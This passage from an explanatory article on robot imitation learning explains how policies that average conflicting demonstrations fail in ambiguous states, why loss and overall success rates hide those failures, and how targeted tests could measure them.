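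These datasets are small and mostly simulated. Datres and colleagues don't know whether large collections of real robot data are equally unambiguous, and their method does not yet work for recordings that describe the state only with images. Pan and colleagues leave open how much disagreement appears when one policy learns many tasks.

### Errors that average scores miss

Researchers cannot detect averaging from prediction error on held-out demonstrations, because the averaged action minimises squared error. Pan and colleagues found that regression, flow and MIP had the same validation loss but different success rates.

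Their proposed measure of manifold adherence has a similar weakness. It calculates how much of the policy's action lies outside the space spanned by expert actions from neighbouring states. The average of two of those expert actions always lies inside that space. At the obstacle, where the action is a single number, the experts' actions span the whole line, so driving into the centre would count as zero deviation. The measure may still detect other implausible actions.

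Overall success can also be uninformative simply because ambiguous states can be rare. Suppose 5% of runs reach an ambiguous state, and the policy always crashes there but succeeds otherwise. Its success rate is 95%, which looks good on most robot benchmarks. The problem has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 trials on a real robot.

The range of strategies a policy uses can also mislead if every run starts from a different state. By this measure, the regression policy in UR3 BlockPush seemed as varied as the generative ones. Repeating the test from one fixed starting state would show whether a policy can use more than one strategy from that state or whether its strategy depends on where it starts. Neither result shows whether the actions are safe, so a test has to record safety separately.

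### Tests aimed at averaging

A useful test starts from situations where the demonstrators chose differently. For the obstacle, that means placing the vehicle exactly on the centre line and then a few centimetres to either side, in case the policy changes sides within a narrow band. For a robot arm, a tester could place an object at the same distance from two good grasps. Pan and colleagues also chose symmetrical states, but used them to look for clusters of actions rather than to measure a failure rate.

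At each of these states, the tester can sample many actions from the policy and assign each one to a demonstrated strategy or to the gap between strategies. The share in the gap measures how often the policy takes in-between actions. A regression policy gives the same action each time it is run on a state, so the tester should instead vary the state in small steps. Measuring how much of the gap is dangerous also helps, because a speed between two demonstrated speeds may be safer than either.

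For complete runs, the tester should record which strategy the robot used, how often each strategy succeeded and how many runs followed none of them. A single success rate would not distinguish a policy that drives well on the left and badly on the right from one that sometimes drives between the two. Reporting success by strategy also reveals when a policy never uses one of the strategies, like the collapsed autoencoder in the tissue task.

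A failure in the middle may not come from averaging. The collapsed autoencoder grasped the sensitive area twice, although it had learned only one side, so those two failures may have been ordinary imprecision. Retraining a regression policy on demonstrations from one side only can help test whether averaging caused its failures. If the policy then succeeds from the same starting states, the conflict between the two sides was probably the cause. If it still fails, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the network or in too few demonstrations. A fair comparison would use datasets of equal size, because halving the data could itself cause failures.

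The failures described here occurred in simulators or on a model abdomen, and none injured anyone. To attribute a real accident to averaging, investigators would need the policy's output just before the accident and the demonstrations from similar situations.
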